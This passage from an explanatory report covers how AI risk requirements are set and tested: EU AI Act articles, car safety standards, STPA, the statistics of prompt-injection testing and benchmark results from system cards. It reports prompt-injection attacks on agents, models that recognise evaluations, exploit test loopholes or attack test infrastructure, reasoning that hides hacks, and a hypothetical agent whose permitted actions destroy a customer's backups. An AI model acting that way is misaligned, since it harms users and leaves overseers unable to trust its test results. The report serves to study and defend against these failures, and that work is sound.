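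*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, add safeguards against those it can't eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't set a numerical limit or specify who makes that judgement.

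Article 9 is more specific about testing. Providers must test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. A company that sells recruitment software can't wait for the test results before deciding what counts as good enough. The thresholds must also suit the system's intended purpose. But the article has no rule for deriving them from the level of risk the company considers acceptable, so a company could comply on paper with a threshold that has little to do with that level.

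*Article 17*, also in the European Commission's text, requires providers to have a written quality management system with procedures for design, data management, changes to the system and incident reports. They must specify which tests they carry out before, during and after development, and how often. They must also keep records and have an accountability framework for managers and other staff. A company can use all this to link each requirement to its evidence, though Article 17 doesn't require it to.

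Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Annex III systems would otherwise have had to comply from 2 August 2026.

These harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into practical instructions. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025.

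As of October 2026, the only harmonised standard available was EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first in a broader suite of standards for providers in every sector. The standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

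CEN-CENELEC's standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) matters more for risk limits. It went to CEN members as a draft in May 2026, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government website on standards and quality, lists it as still under development. Since the Act leaves so much detail to standards, it matters who writes them and how. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent.

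By October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers of these models to a code of practice, but European Parliament Research points out that following the code doesn't bring the same legal presumption as following a standard. For frontier developers, much of the top layer is therefore company policy, set out in their own safety frameworks.

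*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management. The frameworks had concrete capability thresholds, which the general standards lack. But they often didn't make clear why the company had chosen a threshold or how test results translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. These companies therefore had requirements in the middle layers with no recorded link to the risk limit at the top. The paper recommends that future standards require this link. Simeon Campos, a co-author, had already criticised the frameworks for lacking a clear risk tolerance, so the two criticisms aren't fully independent.

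### Safety goals in cars

Articles 9 and 17 don't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU rules. The Digital Omnibus also removed machinery from their direct scope, with equivalent requirements due by August 2028. Car engineers already had a detailed method for deriving requirements from hazards in ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which was published in 2011 and revised in 2018.

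For a car that can brake automatically in an emergency, engineers first consider what would happen if this function went wrong, for instance if the car braked hard on a motorway for no reason. They rate the event by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in such a situation, and how easily the driver or others could still prevent harm. These ratings determine the event's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The engineers then write a safety goal for the whole car, such as "the car must not brake hard at high speed without cause", and give it the same level as the event.

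The next layer is functional safety requirements, which specify what the car must do to meet the goal but not which technology it must use. For example, the car might have to detect a false braking command and cancel it before the car slows dangerously. Technical safety requirements then specify how the car does this. Two processors might compare their results every 10 milliseconds and drop the command if they disagree. Engineers divide these requirements between hardware and software, and later test the parts, the assembled system and the car, each against its own layer of requirements.

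ISO 26262 also allows engineers to split one strict requirement into two less strict ones on redundant parts. Two level B parts can together meet a level D requirement, but only if the engineers show that the parts are sufficiently independent. They have to look for causes that could make both fail, such as a shared power supply or the same bug in both processors. The coding agent's company multiplied 2% by 5% without looking for such causes.

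Car engineers are also more cautious with numbers. ISO 26262 sets target rates for random hardware failures. At level D, for example, such failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation. The standard sets no such targets for software, because software failures aren't random in this way, and a bug causes the same failure every time the same conditions occur. Instead, stricter levels require more demanding methods of design, review and testing. By comparison, the coding agent's percentages for software safeguards are ambitious, and they are meaningful only for a stated mix of attempts.

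### What machine learning changes

A program trained to detect pedestrians can miss one even though its processor works and its code has no bugs. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and this isn't quite a malfunction, since the program does what its training led it to do. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts the car standards to such errors. Engineers following it derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the car, manage data sets as safety-relevant products with their own requirements, and keep checking the system after the car is on the road.

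ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), applies across industries. It's a technical report, so companies can't certify anything against it. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. They can't fully follow those standards for Class II, but other methods can give enough confidence. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. The report also distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI kept separate enough that it can't interfere with one. A large language model that can delete databases would probably belong in Class III, which is a good reason to write the permission system as ordinary code that the model can't change.

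*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), gives the most detailed account of how to get from a system requirement to a model and its data. In one example, a driverless car approaches a crossing, and its object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions when the car is 50 metres away. At this stage the requirement doesn't depend on any type of model or metric. If the car also has a conventional sensor that can detect people, engineers can set a less demanding requirement for the learned detector. They can also take human supervision into account, but people tend to trust automated systems too much, so a supervisor may miss the detector's errors.

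The team then defines "correct position" in terms it can measure in an image. The detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and the box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would contain the whole person. Under further performance requirements, the detector must place the person within 5 pixels of the true position and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements extend these requirements to a defined range of lighting conditions and to people in any pose.

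Hawkins and colleagues offer the accuracy of 0.93 only as an illustration, and it isn't obvious how a car could be safe with it. Suppose it means that the detector misses 7% of pedestrians in each video frame. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person in five consecutive frames would be 0.07⁵, or less than 2 in a million. But a person in a dark coat against a dark wall is hard to see in all five frames. Here too, errors can share a cause, so engineers can't derive the safe accuracy for one frame without knowing how errors repeat across frames.

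Data requirements come from the model's requirements. Hawkins and colleagues want them to cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the detector, relevant images are taken from about where the car's camera will be, and a complete set covers all times of day and several kinds of light, including headlights on rural roads. Accuracy applies to labels as well. If people mark pedestrians' positions inconsistently, nobody can tell whether the detector places pedestrians correctly. In eye disease research that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote.

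Balance in the training data matters because a model's good average performance can hide a group for which it works badly. A DeepMind model that predicted acute kidney failure seemed very accurate, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. Checking the data against a requirement for balance between men and women would have revealed this before training. Line 7 of the coding agent's stack has the same purpose, because a model that has learned to be cautious with one type of database may not be cautious with another.

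Requirements can also fail to capture what people intend, leaving what Hawkins and colleagues call a "semantic gap" between the intention and the specification. A human driver fills in much of what "drive carefully near the crossing" means, but a learned component has only its data and the stated requirements. Machine-learning teams are often happy to leave requirements implicit in the data, but this works badly for accidents, because they are so rare that the data contain few examples. Engineers therefore have to validate the requirements themselves, through expert review or by simulating a system that meets them and checking whether it is safe. The pharmacy assistant that reliably gave the adult dose would have failed this check.

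The process also runs upwards, since engineers have to reassess the hazards of the whole system if they find a kind of failure in the finished model that nobody listed at the start. However, AMLAS takes the system's requirements and its acceptable level of risk as given. If that level is too lenient, a team can follow every step correctly and still produce an unsafe product.

These methods fit a coding agent less well than a pedestrian detector. AMLAS focuses on models trained on labelled examples before release, mostly to classify things, but a coding agent's long sequences of commands have no single correct label. Ryan and colleagues also leave frontier models out of their study. They point out that there are more than 400 AI standards but little consensus among engineers on good practice for safe machine learning. A company therefore can't yet just pick one standard and follow it.

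### Can a learned model carry requirements?

Line 6 of the coding agent's stack requires the model to ask before it deletes anything it didn't create. If this were a requirement for a car's software, an engineer could point to the code that meets it, and review and test that code separately. Nobody can do this reliably with a learned model, because training adjusts billions of numbers together and doesn't put the tendency to ask before deleting in a separate part that one team could own or replace. Engineers can therefore allocate requirements to the model as a whole, but not to parts within it.

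AMLAS gets around this by putting requirements on the data and the training process. These give much weaker support to the requirements above them than requirements on parts do. If two processors compare their results and cancel a braking command whenever they disagree, a fault in one of them won't make the car brake. But a data set can include every kind of light and the detector may still miss people at dusk. Hawkins and colleagues are careful to say that data requirements should ensure that it is possible to develop a model that meets its safety requirements. Showing that the team has developed one depends almost entirely on tests of the finished model.

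Another objection, which applies to any system made of parts, is that accidents can happen even when every part meets its requirements. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, often uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs caused a brief sensor signal as they unfolded, and the software treated it as touchdown and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, and the software met its requirements.

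The coding agent could cause a similar loss. One copy of the agent pauses a customer's nightly backups during a long job and never restarts them. Another deletes backups older than 30 days. After a month no backups are left, so when a disk fails, the customer loses the data on it. The count of unauthorised destructive actions in the company's register is still zero, because the agents had permission both to pause the backups and to delete the old ones.

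*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, describes the control of a hazard as a hierarchy that runs from government and regulators through companies and managers to staff and the physical process. Laws, policies and instructions pass down through the levels, and reports about what is happening pass up. People at every level adapt to pressure on costs and workload, often without knowing what others have changed. Each change may be sensible on its own, but together they bring the system closer to an accident.

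Leveson built on this work to develop System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which she and John Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller gets. For each command a controller can give, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to let it last too long or stop too soon. Finally, they look for ways each dangerous case could happen and derive requirements to prevent them.

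Applied to the coding agent, the analysis might produce these entries:

| Command | Dangerous case | Possible cause | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a database | It is in live use | The inventory is out of date | The permission system also checks for recent traffic |
| Pause backups | The pause lasts too long | The agent finishes its job without restarting them | Backups restart automatically after 12 hours |
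| Delete old backups | No newer backup exists | The agent checks only how old the files are | The storage system always keeps the latest working backup |

STPA deals well with the objection about interactions. The second and third entries prevent the loss of all backups, which happened without any single part of the system failing. The first addresses the shared cause that made the earlier calculation wrong by a factor of 100. These faults were easy to find because the example was built to contain them. In a real system, analysts might not think to include the inventory in their diagram, and they may not know that both safeguards use it.

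The method partly resolves the problem that a model has no separable parts, because all three new requirements apply to ordinary software around the model, which engineers can inspect. But analysts can't list all of a coding agent's possible commands, as they can for a car's brakes, which accept only a few. The agent can run almost any command and can write a program that deletes a database days later. Analysts can still group its commands by their effects.

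It's also harder to work out why the model would give a dangerous command. In STPA, analysts look for flaws in a controller's picture of the situation, such as a belief that a live database is a test copy. They can read a conventional controller's code to see how it forms that picture. They can read a language model's reasoning too, but in Google's small training run, penalizing the reasoning led to more hacks that didn't appear in the reasoning.

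Finally, STPA produces no probabilities, and Leveson is sceptical of assigning them to software at all, so the company can't use it to show that the agent takes fewer than one unauthorised destructive action per million tasks. But it can use the analysis to make the limit on shared causes testable. With the new traffic check in place, testers can count how often a live database has both the wrong label and no recent traffic. A payroll archive that the customer opens once a year could easily have both.

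## How robustness requirements are written and tested

The coding agent's limit of one attempted destructive action per 1,000 tasks covers mistakes in ordinary work, but not deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or code file. An agent that reads them during a customer's task might follow them as if the customer had written them.

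Nobody can test a requirement that "the system shall be robust". One team might misspell 500 requests, find that the agent handles them all, and report that it is robust, while another hires professional attackers who get past its defenses on their second day and reports that it isn't. The requirement provides no basis for deciding which team is right.

### The parts of a testable requirement

A testable version has to state the range of inputs or conditions, the behaviour the system must preserve, how often it may fail, how much effort the attacker can make, and how confident the company wants to be in the result. For the coding agent it might look like this, with invented numbers:

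| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Coding tasks in which the agent reads a file, web page or message where an outsider has planted instructions |
| Behaviour to preserve | The agent doesn't delete data or send it anywhere unless the user asked for that, and it still completes the user's task |
| Permitted failure rate | At most 1 in 100 attack campaigns succeeds |
| Attacker's effort | Up to 100 attempts per campaign. The attacker sees how the agent responds to each |
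| Confidence | 95%, from tests of the version that customers will use |

If the requirement did not mention completing the task, an agent that refused all work would pass. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports both refusals of malicious requests and success on legitimate ones in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. (A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards.) In Anthropic's coding tests, a requirement that covered only refusals would have favoured Claude Sonnet 5, which refused 92.4% of malicious requests, compared with 89.0% for Opus 5. But Sonnet 5 succeeded on only 91.6% of legitimate or ambiguous requests, compared with 99.8% for Opus 5.

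The attacker's effort matters because a 1% success rate could describe an amateur's first try or a month's work by a well-funded team. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes a process in which developers first assess attackers' capabilities and resources, then use that assessment to choose safeguards and judge how well they work.

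Companies also need to distinguish the measured failure rate from their confidence in it. Ten tests and 10,000 tests without a failure both give an observed rate of zero, but ten tests are weak evidence that the true rate is low. The failure rate that a requirement permits can serve as the threshold for a key control indicator in the risk register.

### Average case and worst case

Robustness requirements come in two mathematical forms. The average-case form limits the probability of failure over a distribution *D*, which describes what inputs occur and how often:

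P(failure on an input drawn from *D*) ≤ *ε*

The worst-case form allows no failure at all within a stated set *S*:

no failure on any input in *S*

The average-case form fits when nobody is choosing inputs to make the system fail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) mentions a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, which can change how the images look. The hospital could collect images from the new machine and require its model to miss at most 2% of the fractures in them. The model might still misread an odd image, but that is tolerable if such images are rare.

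Attackers make rare inputs common. If an agent fails only when its input contains a particular sentence, and that happens once in a million inputs from ordinary customers, its failure rate with them is a thousand times lower than the limit of 1 in 1,000. But once somebody finds the sentence and puts it on a popular web page, the agent fails whenever it reads that page. The worst-case form is therefore better suited to attacks, and also to failures that the company can't accept even once.

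Testers can show that a system meets a worst-case requirement only if the set of cases it covers is small or mathematically simple. If a permission system handles 72 combinations of command and database, testers can try all 72. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no change to the pixels below a certain size alters the answer. Neither method can cover everything an outsider might write on a web page, so testers have to search for failures, and a better search might find one they missed. The coding agent's requirement is a compromise because it sets a probability, as an average-case requirement does, but each test is a whole campaign by someone looking for the worst case.

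Machine-learning researchers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on altered data. The smaller the difference, the more robust the model. A small difference is a poor requirement by itself, because a model that is right 60% of the time on both kinds of data would count as more robust than one that drops from 99% to 95%. As Nolte and colleagues point out, the result also depends on the accuracy metric, so a developer could choose the metric that makes its model look most robust.

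### What Article 15 requires and leaves undefined

*Article 15* in the European Commission's text requires high-risk systems in the European Union to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which providers may achieve through backups. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The system must also resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance, for instance by manipulating its training data. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The version at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same starting dates for *Article 15* as for Articles 9 and 17.

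Article 15 of the EU AI Act lists some conditions that a system must withstand but sets no numerical thresholds. The provider decides what failure rate to permit, how much effort to assume from an attacker, and how much confidence to require in the results. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, but by October 2026 no harmonised standard covered robustness.

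The required level is also ambiguous, since "appropriate" sounds more lenient than "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues argue that "appropriate" robustness means "as resilient as possible", and that providers should take account of the system's purpose, the state of the art and the residual risk. For attacks, the article requires only that systems be "resilient". They read this as a slightly lower standard, perhaps because providers have less control over attackers than over their own errors. This reading fits the wording, but it applies the lower standard to failures that somebody is trying to cause.

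Article 15 also uses "robustness" more narrowly than engineers do, limiting it to problems with unintentional causes and treating deliberate ones as cybersecurity. Recruitment software that misreads a CV because of its unusual layout has a robustness problem, but if an applicant hides instructions in the CV to get a better score, the problem is cybersecurity. If the applicant unknowingly used a template that already contained those instructions, lawyers could argue for either. A provider that tests for all three cases doesn't need to settle which category applies, but if a provider gives robustness and cybersecurity to different teams, neither team may test for the template case.

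Several other terms lack definitions. It is unclear whether "lifecycle" includes the design phase. "Model flaws", which providers must address where appropriate, has no established meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a system could count as performing "consistently" if its performance metric varies little over time. A system that performs equally badly every month would meet this definition, so the definition makes sense only with a minimum performance level.

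The article also applies to whole systems, while most robustness research is about models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and then combine the results. Multiplying the components' failure rates can give a badly wrong estimate, as the coding agent's outdated inventory showed.

### How many clean tests a limit requires

If a system fails in a share *p* of tasks and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company wants a system that exceeds the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing. It therefore sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and takes logarithms:

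*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

So if *n* independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This rule gives the coding agent's figures of about 3,000 clean tests for a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 3 million for a limit of 1 in a million. If each test takes a minute, 3 million tests would keep one computer busy for nearly six years, or a thousand computers for about two days. That is practical for automated tests, but not if a person has to design each attack.

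For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure also raises the number of tests needed. At 95% confidence, one failure in 3,000 tests shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630. To meet the limit of 1 in 1,000, the company would have needed about 4,750 tests with no more than one failure. It should choose the number of tests in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the figures look good has more chances to pass by luck.

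The 95% means that a system with a failure rate right at the limit would fail the test 19 times out of 20. It isn't the probability that the system meets its limit. If a company tests 14 versions of a model with failure rates right at the limit, each on fresh tasks, there is about an even chance that at least one passes.

Tests are also less independent than they look. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 simulated environments, with 10 prompt injection attempts in each. None succeeded with the company's strongest safeguards on. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.23%. If the 10 attempts in each environment always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 129 independent tests, and the bound would be 2.3%.

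The same test without the safeguards suggests which figure to trust. In that test, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. If successes had been independent and equally likely in every environment, about 40 of the 129 environments would have had at least one, but only 11 did. Successes clearly cluster, so 0.23% is too low. Both figures also apply only to environments like the ones Anthropic chose.

### When an attacker can try again

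If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. A requirement that limits failures to 1% of attempts therefore offers little protection against someone who can keep trying for a few hours.

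To limit the chance of a success within 100 independent attempts to 1%, the company would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 1 in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 attempts with no successes. Testers could instead run 300 campaigns of 100 attempts each, again with no successes. The number of attempts is the same, but only the campaigns have to be independent of each other. This is a safer assumption, because attempts within a campaign usually aren't independent.

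Measurements on older models show that the formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Using the 4.7% rate, the formula gives a fairly close 38% for ten attempts, but 99% for 100. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that attacks on an agent operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the figure after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

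The formula gives too high a figure when some situations are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half, the average is 1%, but the chance of success within 100 attempts is 43%, not the 63% the formula gives. The formula can also give too low a figure if the attacker learns from each failure. Companies therefore have to measure the success rate at the number of attempts in the requirement rather than calculate it from the success rate for a single attempt.

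Some attackers get many attempts from a single instruction. Anthropic warns that one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If the instruction works 0.2% of the time and 10,000 agents read the page, 20 of them will follow it on average, whether or not their failures are independent.

### Results from 2026

Developers now often publish the number of attempts along with the success rate. Gray Swan built a newer prompt injection benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. Its attacks are designed to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or spending money. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 1,130 of these attacks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results for a set of 1,810.

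In other tests, Anthropic used Shade, a program also from Gray Swan that improves its attacks with practice. Some results come from tests with safeguards called probes, which inspect material before the agent acts on it. "Auto mode" adds a second safeguard that blocks dangerous actions. The Opus 5 results below are for the model with extended reasoning.

| Source | Model and test | Attack budget | Successful attacks |
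|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, 1,130 Gray Swan attacks | 1 attempt | 0.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, same attacks | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol, same attacks | 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, same 1,810 attacks | 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, coding, Shade | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
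| Anthropic | Same, with probes | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, browser | 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios | 3.7% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
| Anthropic | Same, with auto mode | 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios | None |

GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% attack success rate is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because the figures come from different tests. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was included in both, succeeded 20.0% of the time in one and 27.0% in the other. Comparisons within each test are more reliable. Astra's rate was about two thirds lower than its predecessor's, and Opus 5's was a tenth of Sol's. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference probably didn't favour Claude.

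The attacker's success rate in the coding results depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but within 200 attempts the attacker got through in about a third of the scenarios. Even with probes, it succeeded in 4 of 40, far more than the 1 in 100 campaigns allowed by the invented requirement, though Shade had twice as many attempts. Even if the attacker had failed in all 40, 40 campaigns would be too few to show a rate as low as 1 in 100.

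Results for one kind of task don't carry over to another. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 was slightly more robust than Opus 5 at coding, where 0.45% of attacks on it succeeded. When it acted as a browser agent, 29.7% of attacks succeeded.

OpenAI also publishes averages that look more reassuring. In OpenAI's own tests of planted instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on average, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks differ from Gray Swan's, so the figure doesn't contradict the 8.5%, but an executive who saw only the average might think the problem was nearly solved. For jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity tests, compared with 59% for Sol. In another jailbreak test, the attacker can respond to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI counts the model as passing that test only if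 it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, which is much closer to what a requirement needs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic also warns in the card that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as developers learn to defend against it. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases, and warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that hadn't generated any of the training data. This helps show whether Astra can resist attacks it wasn't trained on, but the prompts still don't change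 in response to its defences.

Shade's 0.56% success rate in the coding test could be too high or too low for a real attacker. Shade adapts its attacks, but it had practised on earlier models before Anthropic ran it on Opus 5, and an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might succeed more often. Real attackers might also succeed less often, because Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, while they usually don't know the exact set-up of their target and risk detection with each attempt. Anthropic used to pay outsiders to attack its latest model directly, which would help to settle this, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the system card.

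Adaptation also matters when safeguards are layered, because an attacker may find something that gets past every layer. Anthropic describes auto mode's two safeguards as failing independently, because the probes inspect incoming data and the other safeguard checks outgoing actions. Their positions alone don't establish this, but Anthropic tested them together, so its result of zero successful attacks holds whether or not they fail independently. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing safeguards separately to find the weak one and together to find problems that appear only in combination.

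### Conditions that change after release

The 3/*n* rule holds only for the conditions in the tests. If the coding agent fails in 1 in 1,000 tasks with the databases it has met in testing, but in 5% of tasks with a new type, and the new type grows to 10% of all tasks, its overall failure rate becomes

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

This is almost six times the limit, although nobody has changed the agent.

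Nolte and colleagues note that a system can also change the conditions it operates in, even if the model has stopped learning, because its outputs influence the people and data around it. If recruitment software ranks a certain style of CV higher, applicants may start to copy that style, and after a year the CVs may look quite different from those in the tests. A good requirement therefore specifies which changes trigger new tests, such as a new type of database or a shift in how applicants write.

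### Models that recognise tests

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind don't solve the problem. Suppose it recognises 90% of 3,000 tests and behaves perfectly in them. The company can learn about real use only from the other 300, so finding no failures shows a failure rate below 1%, not 0.1%. The testers may not know which tests the model didn't recognise, or whether there were any.

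In one OpenAI test, models worked on extremely hard hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking the test's own infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to do so in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, and advises reading such results alongside its findings on models that recognise evaluations. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but OpenAI found that Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

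Tests based on real work may be harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But employees' tasks rarely contain attacks, so a company has to plant some to measure robustness against attackers. The model may then recognise the test because of the planted attack.

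## How risk requirements control training, release and operation

A company that measures how often attackers get past its coding agent must also decide what to do if the rate exceeds its limit. Frontier developers make such decisions in advance in their safety frameworks, the published documents on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Most frameworks use risk tiers, levels of capability or risk that make specified safeguards mandatory.

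### From forecast to reassessment

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers training, release and operation. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, deals with severe risks from the most advanced models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The lead drafters had 5 to 15 companies in mind, but warn that hundreds of models may exceed that threshold within a few years.

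Under Commitment 1, a company that signs the code adopts a framework that includes forecasts. For each risk with tiers, the company estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. If it expects to reach the next tier in six months, but its engineers need nine to build the protection against theft for that tier, it learns of the three-month gap in time to act.

The company also chooses trigger points for testing, such as a date, an amount of computing power used in training, or an expansion to more users. At each one it runs quick tests, often automated, and looks more closely if the results are worrying. At a minimum, it must do a full assessment before putting the model on the market. The company identifies the risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, and compares them with the tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above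 the model's current level.

The comparison needs a safety margin, because a model may be more capable than its test score suggests. An invented developer draws the line for a tier at a score of 60% on a set of hacking tasks. In the past, users have got up to 8 points more out of its models than its own testers did, and scores rise by about 5 points between one trigger point and the next. The company should therefore act when the score reaches

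60 − 8 − 5 = 47%

If it tested twice as often, the score would rise only about 2.5 points between tests, and it could wait until the score reached 49.5%. The code lists both kinds of uncertainty and the chance that safeguards fail, but each company chooses its own margin.

Under Commitment 4, signatories may go on developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If they have not, or if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again before they proceed, and withhold, restrict or recall it where necessary. The rule is strict, but each company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company with lenient criteria can comply easily.

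Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report detailing its reasons for proceeding. After release, it monitors the model, for instance through user feedback and reports of misuse. It also gives independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The company may not train its models on these evaluators' tests without permission, because training on them would make the results unreliable. It reassesses the framework every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests the risks are no longer acceptable.

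### How quickly companies must report incidents

Commitment 9 of the code covers serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm in which the model was involved | First report to the authorities |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | Within 5 days |
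| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as it has to report a security breach, probably because a breach can still spread to other victims, so the authorities can do more with an early warning. While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

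The reporting deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, which could be long after the harm. A company that keeps few logs might never find out. The drafters note that relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time anybody looks, so they want companies to have record-keeping in place before an incident. They also state that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, since a company that feared it was would have a reason not to investigate.

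### Three companies' frameworks

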